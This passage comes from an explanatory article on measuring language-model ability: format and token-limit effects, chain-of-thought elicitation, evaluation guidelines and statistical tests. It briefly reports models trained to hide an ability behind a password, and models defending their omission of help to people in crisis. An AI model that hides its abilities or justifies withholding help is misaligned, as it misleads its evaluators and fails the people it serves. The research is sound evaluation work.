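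Fan also questions whether the strongest models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent with JSON on 133 AIME problems. It solved ten problems only with free text and three only with JSON, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Its 4-point drop on GPQA wasn't significant either. Combining the two tests gives p = 0.02, but Fan describes that analysis as exploratory. With extended thinking on, Opus scored 94.7 per cent on AIME with JSON. JSON may slightly lower accuracy on problems near the limit of such a model's ability, but these tests are too small to establish that.

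### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 gains in one study and loses in another

Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON slightly improved Haiku's accuracy on mathematics, while Fan reported a loss of 36 points. The tests differed in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Change with JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |
| Schema | Reasoning and answer | Seven sections, some with nested fields |
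| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Problems | 500 from MATH-500 | 100 from the hardest level of MATH |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Scorer | Language-model judge | JSON answer field, or else the last number |

In Fan's other experiments, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent with a schema containing only a reasoning field and an answer field, compared with 86.0 per cent for free text in the same set of runs. With the long schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0 per cent. Either shortening the schema or raising the limit removed most of the loss, so the collapse came mainly from combining a long schema with a low limit.

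Difficulty contributes to the 37-point gap between the studies because harder problems need more working. On GSM8K, Haiku scored 96 per cent with both free text and the long schema. But the free-form scores on the two mathematics tests differ by only 3 points, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

The scoring method can also inflate the measured penalty. When Lee and colleagues replaced fixed extraction rules with a language-model judge on MATH-500, the average penalty fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, because the rules had missed correct answers. Such errors probably matter less in Fan's test, where all the answers are plain numbers.

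### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The order of the fields matters because a model writes from left to right and can use only the text it has already written. These two answers to a Last Letter question contain the same information:

```
{"answer": "NRDN",
 "reasoning": "Ian gives N, Peter R, Bernard D, Stephen N."}

{"reasoning": "Ian gives N, Peter R, Bernard D, Stephen N.",
 "answer": "NRDN"}
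```

In the first example, the model gives its answer before it writes any working, so the explanation can't help it find the letters. In the second, it can read the letters from text it has already written. A schema with only an answer field has the same problem as the first example. On Fan's hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 17 per cent when the prompt asked only for `{"answer": <number>}` and 59 per cent when it also asked for a reasoning field first. A reasoning model depends less on the order of the fields because it can do its working before it starts the JSON.

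A more thorough remedy is to keep the format out of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues first asked the model for a free-form answer without mentioning a format, then asked it to convert that answer in a second call. Compared with reasoning and formatting in one response, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and significantly lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. On MATH-500, all six open models came within about a point of their free-form accuracy or exceeded it.

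On some tests the second call raised accuracy well above the free-form baseline, by 8 points for OLMo 3.1 32B on GPQA. Converting a finished answer shouldn't make it more accurate, so part of the gain probably doesn't come from separating the two tasks. During the second call, the model may have reworked the problem or completed answers that were cut off. Two calls also use about twice as many tokens.

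Switching on a model's thinking mode achieves a similar separation within one call. It improved 43 of the 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, but made 11 worse, mostly on ZebraLogic. Nguyen and colleagues describe another single-call method, in which the software starts enforcing the format only after the model has reasoned freely and written a trigger token.

Fan put both stages in one prompt, telling the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON. The share of the loss recovered is

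recovery = (reasoning first − simultaneous) / (free text − simultaneous)

| Model | Free text | Simultaneous JSON | Reasoning first | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | over 100% |

The recovery figures probably overstate the benefit of reasoning first, because the two-stage prompt also asked for a much shorter JSON object. In Fan's test of different schemas, Haiku scored 86 per cent with a similarly short one even without a separate reasoning stage, so the shorter schema could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47 per cent with that schema, about 10 points less than when it reasoned first, so the order does seem to help that model. A cleaner test would use the same schema in both conditions.

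### Forced function calls

Many applications get structured answers through function calls. The developer describes a function, such as one that submits an answer, and the model replies with the function's name and its inputs, usually in JSON. The developer can either force the model to call the function or let it decide whether to.

Forcing the call produced the worst result in Fan's study. On the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored:

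| How the model had to answer | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no fixed schema | 51% | 436 |
| Prompt with the long schema | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The forced responses contained only the function's inputs, with no working before them. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text before its function call, scored 88 per cent, about the same as with free text.

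Function calls don't necessarily reduce accuracy if the model has room to reason. Yuan and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o and again found no effect on most of their datasets. Accuracy was higher on five of the eight datasets than when the prompt only asked for JSON. Most of the datasets were easier for the model than Fan's problems, which may also have helped.

Even when a function call follows the schema exactly, the model may have chosen the wrong function or the wrong inputs. In Verma's tests, enforcing a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5 to 100 per cent, but its share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement didn't make them more accurate. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores structure and content separately so that a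 gain in valid calls isn't mistaken for a gain in correct ones.

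## What a low score can show about what a model is able to do

A tester who saw only GPT-4o-mini's score with forced function calls would have badly underestimated the model. Every test carries some of this risk, because a score reflects how the model performed with one prompt, one token budget and one answer representation. Elicitation is the attempt to get better performance from the model. It is hard to know when a tester has tried enough to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

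### Why a success tells more than a failure

To claim that a model can do a task is to claim that it succeeds reliably under at least one set of suitable conditions. To claim that it can't is to claim that it fails under all of them. If C is the collection of suitable conditions, then

can do the task: the model succeeds under some c in C

cannot do the task: the model fails under every c in C

One success can establish the first claim, but one failure rules out only the conditions of that test.

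Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* how they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the team would have had good reason to think the model couldn't do the task.

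Successes need checking too, because a model can guess or recall a published answer. Wei's team read 50 correct solutions to GSM8K word problems and found sound reasoning in nearly all of them, probably because it is hard to reach the right number by accident. A lucky answer is much more likely on yes-or-no questions, so a single correct answer to one shows very little.

Even under fixed conditions, a run of failures only puts an upper limit on the model's success rate. If the model fails all n independent attempts, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This is 11 per cent for 25 attempts, the number Apple's team analysed at each puzzle size, and 1 per cent for 300.

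A model may also leave something out because it judged that the answer didn't need it. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, points out that the output is the same whether a model chose to omit something or was unable to include it. A follow-up experiment therefore gave 22 models the marking criteria and checked whether they could tell text that met a criterion from text that didn't. Failure to tell the difference accounted for only 4 per cent of the lost marks. But when the models received their own account of what was missing, their new replies met the criterion only 53 per cent of the time, so recognising a good answer was evidently easier than producing one. The models also often defended the omission, and when the missing item was practical help, they argued in 39 per cent of their explanations that leaving it out had been right.

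### What chain-of-thought prompting brought out

Arithmetic reasoning is the best example of an ability that testers missed. Before 2022, they usually showed a model a few questions with their answers and then asked a new question. Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to eight such examples and left the models unchanged. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
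|---|---|---|
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |

The team also used LaMDA 137B to test why the examples helped. Accuracy stayed near 6 per cent whether the model wrote a row of dots before its answer or gave its reasoning after it. The model needed to write the steps before its answer, since neither extra tokens nor a reminder of relevant facts was enough to raise accuracy.

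However, the worked examples might have taught the models how to solve the problems. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after each question, then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of what it then did.

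The score on MultiArith depended on which phrase was added to the prompt. "Let's think" gave 57.5 per cent, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 per cent and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 per cent, about the same as no phrase at all.

One of the paper's apparent gains comes from how the baseline was measured. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. Guessing would score about 50, so the lower figure can't measure the model's knowledge of the subject. With the plain prompt "The answer is" used to get the final answer, the model scored 54.3 per cent without step-by-step reasoning and 52.3 with it, a loss of 2 points instead of a gain of 42.

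### Models that reason without being asked

The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting is now harder to measure because many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks only for the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented models from doing this.

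They then tested 29 open models, six larger ones and Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with any reasoning mode switched off. Each model answered the same questions in three ways:

- **With chain of thought**, after a prompt to think step by step.
- **With a requested answer**, after a prompt to give only the final answer.
- **With a forced answer.** Software wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

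On MATH-500, chain of thought raised Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The model had run past 16 tokens on 79 per cent of the questions when asked for the answer alone. If such long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

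where w is the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The choice between the two baselines changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. It also reversed the apparent effect of showing five solved questions with answers only. On GSM8K, these examples lowered the accuracy of requested answers by an average of 5.7 points but raised that of forced answers by 2.9. The examples had almost stopped the models from reasoning unasked, cutting the share of long answers from 44 to 4 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the drop in accuracy might have concluded that the examples confused the models.

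A low score on forced answers shows what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but it is weak evidence of how well the same model reasons when it can write out its steps. Ariel and colleagues warn that starting a model's reply for it and cutting the reply short can change how some models answer, so neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

The current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Where testers can still set the reasoning effort, a score measures the model's performance at that setting. Success at low effort is good evidence of an ability, but a model that fails at low effort may still succeed at a higher setting. In Ku's law-school test, the thinking setting mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

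Prompting a model to reason doesn't always raise its score. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because the reasoning left too few tokens for valid JSON. Mistral-7B's share of valid answers fell from 70 to 7 per cent. The paper treats each change as a property of the model and the prompt together.

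Worked examples in a prompt used to help show what a model could do, but they can now hide it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on GSM8K using three older open models, including Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics. For the two rows with examples, the table gives the best score among the versions tested.

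| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower when the prompt included examples from the dataset than when it contained only the problem. Pushkin's team suggests that imitating an unfamiliar style and format distracts a model from the mathematics. The good results with examples the model wrote itself fit that explanation.

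The paper reports a loss of about 5 points for Qwen, but in its table, one prompt with dataset examples scores within a point of the prompt containing only the problem. The scoring method made a much larger difference. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0 per cent using a fixed rule to find the dataset's answer marker and 86.9 per cent using a second prompt to ask the model for the number.

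### When "you prompted it wrongly" excuses too much

Because of these cases, anyone who believes a model has an ability can answer any bad result by saying that a better prompt would have worked. Testers can't try every prompt, so they can't refute this. If they always accepted it, no score could count against a model, and the claim that a model has a hidden ability would predict nothing.

A claim that a model can't do something becomes testable when it is limited to specific conditions. "This model can't plan" is too broad, but a tester can defend the claim that a model fails at a particular puzzle in three formats, with a stated token budget, after a week of work on the prompts. Another team can then refute the claim by finding an easy change that works. *Structured but Silent* (2026) limits its conclusion in this way. It reports a gap between the information in four small models' internal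 states and what the models put into words, but says this finding applies to its test conditions and doesn't rule out that other prompts or training could close the gap. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) recommends that testers fix the number of attempts and the criteria for success in advance, so that they can't change either after seeing the results.

The value of a failure also depends on how well the method finds abilities that are there. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d the probability that the test would bring it out if it did. After a failure,

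P(the model has the ability) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a model is initially judged 50 per cent likely to have an ability, failing a weak test that a model with the ability would pass 30 per cent of the time (d = 0.3) lowers that probability only to 41 per cent. Failing a thorough test with d = 0.9 lowers it to 9 per cent. Blaming a low score on bad prompts amounts to arguing that d was low, so people who make this argument should be able to name a better test.

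Testers can estimate d by using models whose abilities they know. *The Elicitation Game* trains models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then tests which elicitation techniques recover the ability without the password. This is a useful control, but a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model doesn't use.

### Deciding which failures to fix

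An evaluator who repairs every failure will end up measuring the repairs. Guidelines from METR (2024) therefore divide failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix works on almost all tasks | The model does part of the task and leaves the rest to someone else | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
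| Tradeoff: a fix that helps here may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it beforehand on practice tasks, or treat it as spurious |

The tester first uses practice tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training, then runs the model on a separate set of test tasks. For each test run that falls short of the best score, the tester records why. In the final report, the writers state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

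Under METR's guidelines, an attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to spot a spurious failure, and the model should make the same mistake repeatedly. This test is practical, but separating spurious failures from real ones still takes judgment. METR warns that excusing real failures as spurious would overestimate a model's abilities. It also describes its advice as informed guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

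The Tower of Hanoi dispute involves both spurious and real failures. Under the guidelines, the failure is spurious if a model gives up on the move list with most of its budget left, but real if it works through the list carefully and still moves the wrong disk, because difficulty with unavoidable mental logic counts as real. The guidelines permit counting the abandoned list as a success, but that would be a mistake here because the dispute is about whether the model could have finished.

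The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs elicitation experiments to find dangerous abilities in models. Its checklist, described in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, includes a proper baseline, a pilot study, checks for leaked test data and a search for glaring failures. AISI researchers report both failed and successful attempts. A record of failed attempts makes a claim that a model lacks an ability credible, because it shows how hard researchers tried to elicit it. AISI also concedes that elicitation is partly a craft, and that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

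### Gains that level off

If further effort stops improving the score, inability becomes a better explanation. The gains can be large before that point. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, from prompts and tools to scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work into steps. They put the gains on one scale:

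compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have given the same improvement without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
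| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Davidson's team took the data from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The estimates are also for models from before 2024. Reasoning models already write a chain of thought, so asking for one would help much less.

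METR (2024) measured several stages of elicitation on GPT-4, using 195 tasks in programming, research and other areas. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks. That training raised the success rate to 30 per cent. Better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step raised it to 38 per cent, but this gain was not statistically significant. Success rates had stopped rising by the time agents had used 500,000 tokens per task.

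Testing only the raw model would have missed most of its ability, and prompts alone might not have revealed it. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The later plateau shows only that the methods METR tried had stopped producing gains, and METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

A plateau is more convincing when different teams reach it separately. METR (2026) compared the time horizons of models run in its own scaffolding with those of the same models run in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Neither product gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffolding.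 Poor scaffolding is therefore a less likely explanation for those models' failures, but the comparison doesn't test what more training could do.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can remove habits that prompts leave in place, such as refusing or giving up early. In the review by Davidson's team, it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* notes that even a few examples can change a model substantially. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, it is more likely to be unable to do the task. In the sequence puzzles of Guo and colleagues, extra training on ideal solutions hardly helped. That is better evidence of a limit than failure on any number of similar prompts, though its strength depends on how well they ran the training.

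### Bringing out an ability or supplying it

METR's guidelines offer a way to tell whether advice in a prompt brings out an ability or supplies it. A failure is spurious if it comes from leaving out text that a tester could include in every task, such as the date or a description of the tools. It is real if the model needs a hint about that particular task to succeed. "Let's think step by step" is clearly permitted, because it could be included in every task.

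It is harder to tell whether worked examples draw out an ability the model already has or teach it a method. In tests by Kojima and colleagues, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7 per cent on MultiArith when asked directly, 78.7 per cent when "Let's think step by step" was added, and 93.0 per cent with eight worked arithmetic examples. The first 61 points of improvement came from drawing out an existing ability. The examples may have added some of the remaining 14 points by supplying a method, or they may just have made the model's working clearer. Their content mattered, because examples from an unrelated multiple-choice test gave a score of only 27.0 per cent.

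Giving the same help to a weaker model is a useful check. If the weaker model also succeeds, the help may be supplying most of the solution. The eight examples that tripled PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K slightly lowered PaLM 8B's, so they could not have contained the whole solution.

The same help can fall on either side of the line, depending on the ability in question:

| Help | What the test can still measure | What it no longer measures |
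|---|---|---|
| General advice to work in steps | Finding and carrying out a method | Deciding to write out the steps |
| Worked examples of similar problems | Applying a method to new cases | Finding a method, if the examples show one |
| A hint for this problem | The rest of the solution | The step in the hint |
| The full algorithm | Carrying out the steps | Finding or stating the algorithm |
| A code interpreter | Stating a method as a program | Carrying out the steps |

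Giving models pseudocode, as Apple did, was therefore fair when testing whether they could carry out a procedure, but it would have spoiled a test of whether they could find one themselves. Fine-tuning can also be fair or spoil a test, depending on what it teaches. Training a model on a few tasks so that it stops giving up doesn't change its ability to solve new ones, but training it on thousands of solved puzzles of the same kind may teach it how to solve them.

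### How much elicitation a test needs

To estimate how a model will perform in everyday use, evaluators should test it with the prompts, tools and effort setting that people will use. More elicitation than that would make the estimate worse. Ariel and colleagues calculated the effect of a mismatch for a team that can use chain of thought with only a third of its models and prompts the rest for the answer alone. If the team chose that third by the models' gains over forced answers, it would lose an extra 13 points of accuracy per chosen model on MATH-500.

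Giving models the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the experiment by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral beat Llama by 16.5 points when the prompt contained only the problem, but lost by 6 points when each model's best result with dataset examples was compared. With the best prompt for each, Mathstral led by less than 2 points. A comparison should therefore either match the intended use or use each model's best prompt from the same list. Putting more effort into one model also distorts the result. METR did most of its work on the GPT-4 agents before transferring the techniques to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and acknowledges that this may have exaggerated the difference between them.

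Ruling out a dangerous capability requires the most thorough elicitation, because users will try many approaches and someone who steals a model can fine-tune it. They may need only one success. A model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts is useless for everyday work, but over 100 independent attempts it has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low average score is therefore weak evidence of safety, and testers need to know how often the model succeeds when someone is trying hard to elicit the capability.

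AISI matches its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. A hint that would spoil a test of reasoning is fair in a safety test if the attacker would already know it, because the danger comes from the person and the model together. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability that testers consider hazardous. The buffer allows for techniques not yet invented, which current testing cannot rule out.

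## How to separate format effects from reasoning effects

A better prompt or a larger budget can raise a low score without showing why it was low. To find the cause, a tester keeps the questions the same, changes one feature of the test at a time, and sees which change removes the failures. The comparison means little if some questions are broken or the scorer misreads the answers, so the tester checks for both problems first.

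### Checks before any comparison

1. Solve every item with an ordinary program that follows the rules in the prompt. This catches impossible puzzles, such as River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three. Then put the program's solutions into the required format and run the scorer on them, to make sure that it accepts correct answers.
2. Work out how many tokens the longest correct answer needs, and leave room for working. Try several token limits on a small batch, and choose one at which almost every reply finishes and accuracy has stopped rising.
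3. Sort the replies into five groups: correct, wrong, truncated, refused or abandoned, and unreadable. Report the size of each group.
4. Read a sample of the rejected replies in each format. If 30 randomly chosen rejections contain no correct answer, scorer errors probably make up less than about 10 per cent of all rejections.

The token limit alone can decide the result. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and changed nothing but the limit.

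| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In a second sweep, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven final answers but corrected none. The average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, so a generous limit is usually the safer choice.

Verma also scored one fixed set of replies with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.4 per cent, and taking the number after the dataset's answer marker gave 87.9. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6, because it often picked a number from the middle of the working. A tester who used a different rule for each format could find a gap of more than 30 points between two identical sets of answers.

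A score that contradicts a known result needs an explanation before anyone interprets it. In the first run of the JSON experiment, Verma got a free-form score of 27.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B, which normally scores above 90 per cent on the same questions. Thinking mode was still on, and the model used up its tokens on reasoning before it reached an answer.

### The truncated replies in a chess study

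In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested whether models can apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar positions. They used 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 with the pieces on random squares. Each model had to recommend a move in JSON, with a reason of at most three sentences. The team considers the share of illegal moves its strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position.

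Claude Opus 4.6 ran with extended thinking off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. A typical complete reply with a legal move took 119 tokens, but 201 replies reached the limit, 200 of them for the random positions. In all 201, the model had started reasoning in ordinary text, although the prompt allowed only JSON. The team counted a truncated reply as an illegal move unless it already contained a legal one.

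| Positions | Replies cut off | Illegal moves, all replies | Illegal moves, complete replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common openings | 0 of 500 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 1 of 500 | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| Pieces on random squares | 200 of 500 | 72.0% | 54.3% |

Pleiss and colleagues defend this scoring by arguing that the prompt defined any departure from the format as a failure. That is reasonable for a test of instruction following. But a reply that stops partway through its working contains no illegal move, so it is not evidence that the model broke the rules of chess.

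Leaving out the truncated replies doesn't give the right figure either, because, as the team points out, the remaining positions are not a random sample. The model may have written more about the harder ones. Of the 300 complete replies for random positions, 163 gave an illegal move. The data therefore put the rate for all 500 between 33 per cent, if every truncated reply would have ended in a legal move, and 72 per cent, if none of the replies counted as failures would have.

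Even 33 per cent is about twice the rate for positions reached by random moves, so truncation can't explain the whole increase. But it leaves the size of the increase very uncertain. Rerunning the 201 positions with a higher limit would resolve this uncertainty and take little compute.

The random positions are also harder. The player to move is in check in 54 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent of the common openings, and models often overlooked the check. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal moves on random boards. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7 per cent after random moves to 51.7 per cent on random boards. Unfamiliar positions seem to cause some illegal moves, but fewer than the headline figures suggest.

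The study includes one easy check on format. Each reply gave the move in two notations, and scoring the second one produced the same pattern, so output notation doesn't explain the result. Both versions came from the same JSON reply, though, so this check can't show whether using JSON affected which move the model chose.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every item appears in every combination of conditions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, tested five models on the same 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of format, persona and urgency, for 22,140 evaluations in total. Because every condition uses the same problems, a difference between two conditions can't come from one of them having easier problems.

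For a reasoning puzzle, three factors matter most: the answer representation, the difficulty, and whether the rules are familiar. With the Tower of Hanoi, the tester could ask for a move list, a program, or single moves from given positions. An altered rule could allow moves only between neighbouring pegs. That rule makes solutions much longer, so the tester should match puzzles by the number of moves instead of the number of disks:

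| Standard rules | Moves | Neighbouring pegs only | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 disks | 31 | 3 disks | 26 |
| 6 disks | 63 | 4 disks | 80 |
| 8 disks | 255 | 5 disks | 242 |

Solving eight disks under the altered rule would take 6,560 moves, so a model could fail because of the length alone. The tester can make several items of each size by relabelling the disks and pegs.

A comparison of prompt formats should keep everything else the same, including the order of the worked examples. When Verma put the same five examples in five different orders, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 per cent.

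If requiring a format loses the same share of correct answers at every puzzle size, the scorer or the notation is the likely cause, because a small puzzle such as three-disk Tower of Hanoi requires little reasoning and few tokens. If the loss is near zero on small puzzles and grows with size, the answer may be too long for the token budget, errors may be compounding, or following the format may interfere with the reasoning. Counting truncated replies separately shows whether the budget is the problem.

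If a model's programs solve the puzzle at every size but its move lists fail once they get long, the model can state the method but doesn't carry it out reliably. If both work with the standard rules and fail with altered rules of the same length, the model was probably recalling a known solution. A missing ability is most likely when the model fails in every representation, even on small puzzles with enough room to work.

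### A regression model for the results

With many models, items and formats, a regression can separate these effects. The usual form is

logit P(correct) = model + item + format + interactions

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The model term is higher for models that do better overall, and the item term is lower for harder items. The format term is the average effect of a format. An interaction lets that effect vary with, for example, the model, the item's difficulty or the familiarity of the rules.

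The format term alone can't identify a cause, because a faulty scorer, a tight budget and real interference with reasoning can all lower the average by the same amount. They lower it in different places, which is why the interactions carry most of the evidence. Here is an invented example:

| | Program | Move list | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | 95% | 90% | 2.1 |
| Long puzzles | 80% | 20% | 16 |

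On short puzzles, the odds of success are 19 to 1 with a program and 9 to 1 with a move list, an odds ratio of 2.1. On long puzzles, the odds ratio is 16. The interaction between format and length is 16 divided by 2.1, or about 7.6. Its logarithm, about 2.0, would be the interaction coefficient in the regression. A coefficient of zero would mean that a move list lowers the odds by the same factor at every length.

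*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with people, treating each model as a participant. The two groups did about equally well in the reference condition, but under the experimental prompt the models' odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 24 relative to people's. An analysis without the interaction between group and prompt would have averaged these two results together.

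*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this family of models, called generalized linear mixed models, for AI evaluation. "Mixed" means that the regression treats some effects, such as the difficulty of each question, as random draws from a wider population. The tester can then estimate accuracy both on the benchmark and on similar questions outside it. The second estimate is less certain, so a difference between two language models can be clear on the benchmark but unclear for questions of that kind in general.

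Average scores can hide differences in how consistently models answer the same question. In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question about an argument.

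But an interaction isn't necessarily evidence about reasoning, because scoring errors can create one. The table compares a scorer that misses one correct answer in five with a format that lowers the logit by 1 on every item.

| True accuracy | Scorer misses one in five | Logit falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 87% |
| 50% | 40% | 27% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |

The scoring error lowers measured accuracy by 19 points on the easy items and 2 points on the hard ones. On the logit scale, the drops are 1.8 and 0.2, so the regression would show an interaction between format and difficulty even though the model's answers never changed. This is another reason to check the scorer first.

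The regression also needs problem sizes at which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In Song and colleagues' nine-disk test, for example, programs always worked and move lists never did. An ordinary logistic regression can't estimate the size of that difference, because the logits of 0 and 100 per cent are infinite.

### A paired test on 100 items

For one model and two formats, a much simpler test is enough. Suppose a model answers the same 100 puzzles once with a program and once with a move list:

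| | List right | List wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 60 | 22 | 82 |
| Program wrong | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Accuracy is 82 per cent with programs and 63 per cent with lists. The 75 puzzles with the same result in both formats say nothing about which is better. If the format made no difference, the other 25 would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split. With b puzzles right only as a program and c right only as a list,

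χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 3)² / 25 = 19² / 25 = 14.4

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tests. The gap is 19 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 28.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare two ways of scoring the same model. It subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, to correct for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. The corrected formula gives 18² / 25, or 13.0, in this example. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the corrected formula for 25 or more disagreements and an exact calculation from coin-toss probabilities for fewer. All three versions lead to the same conclusion here.

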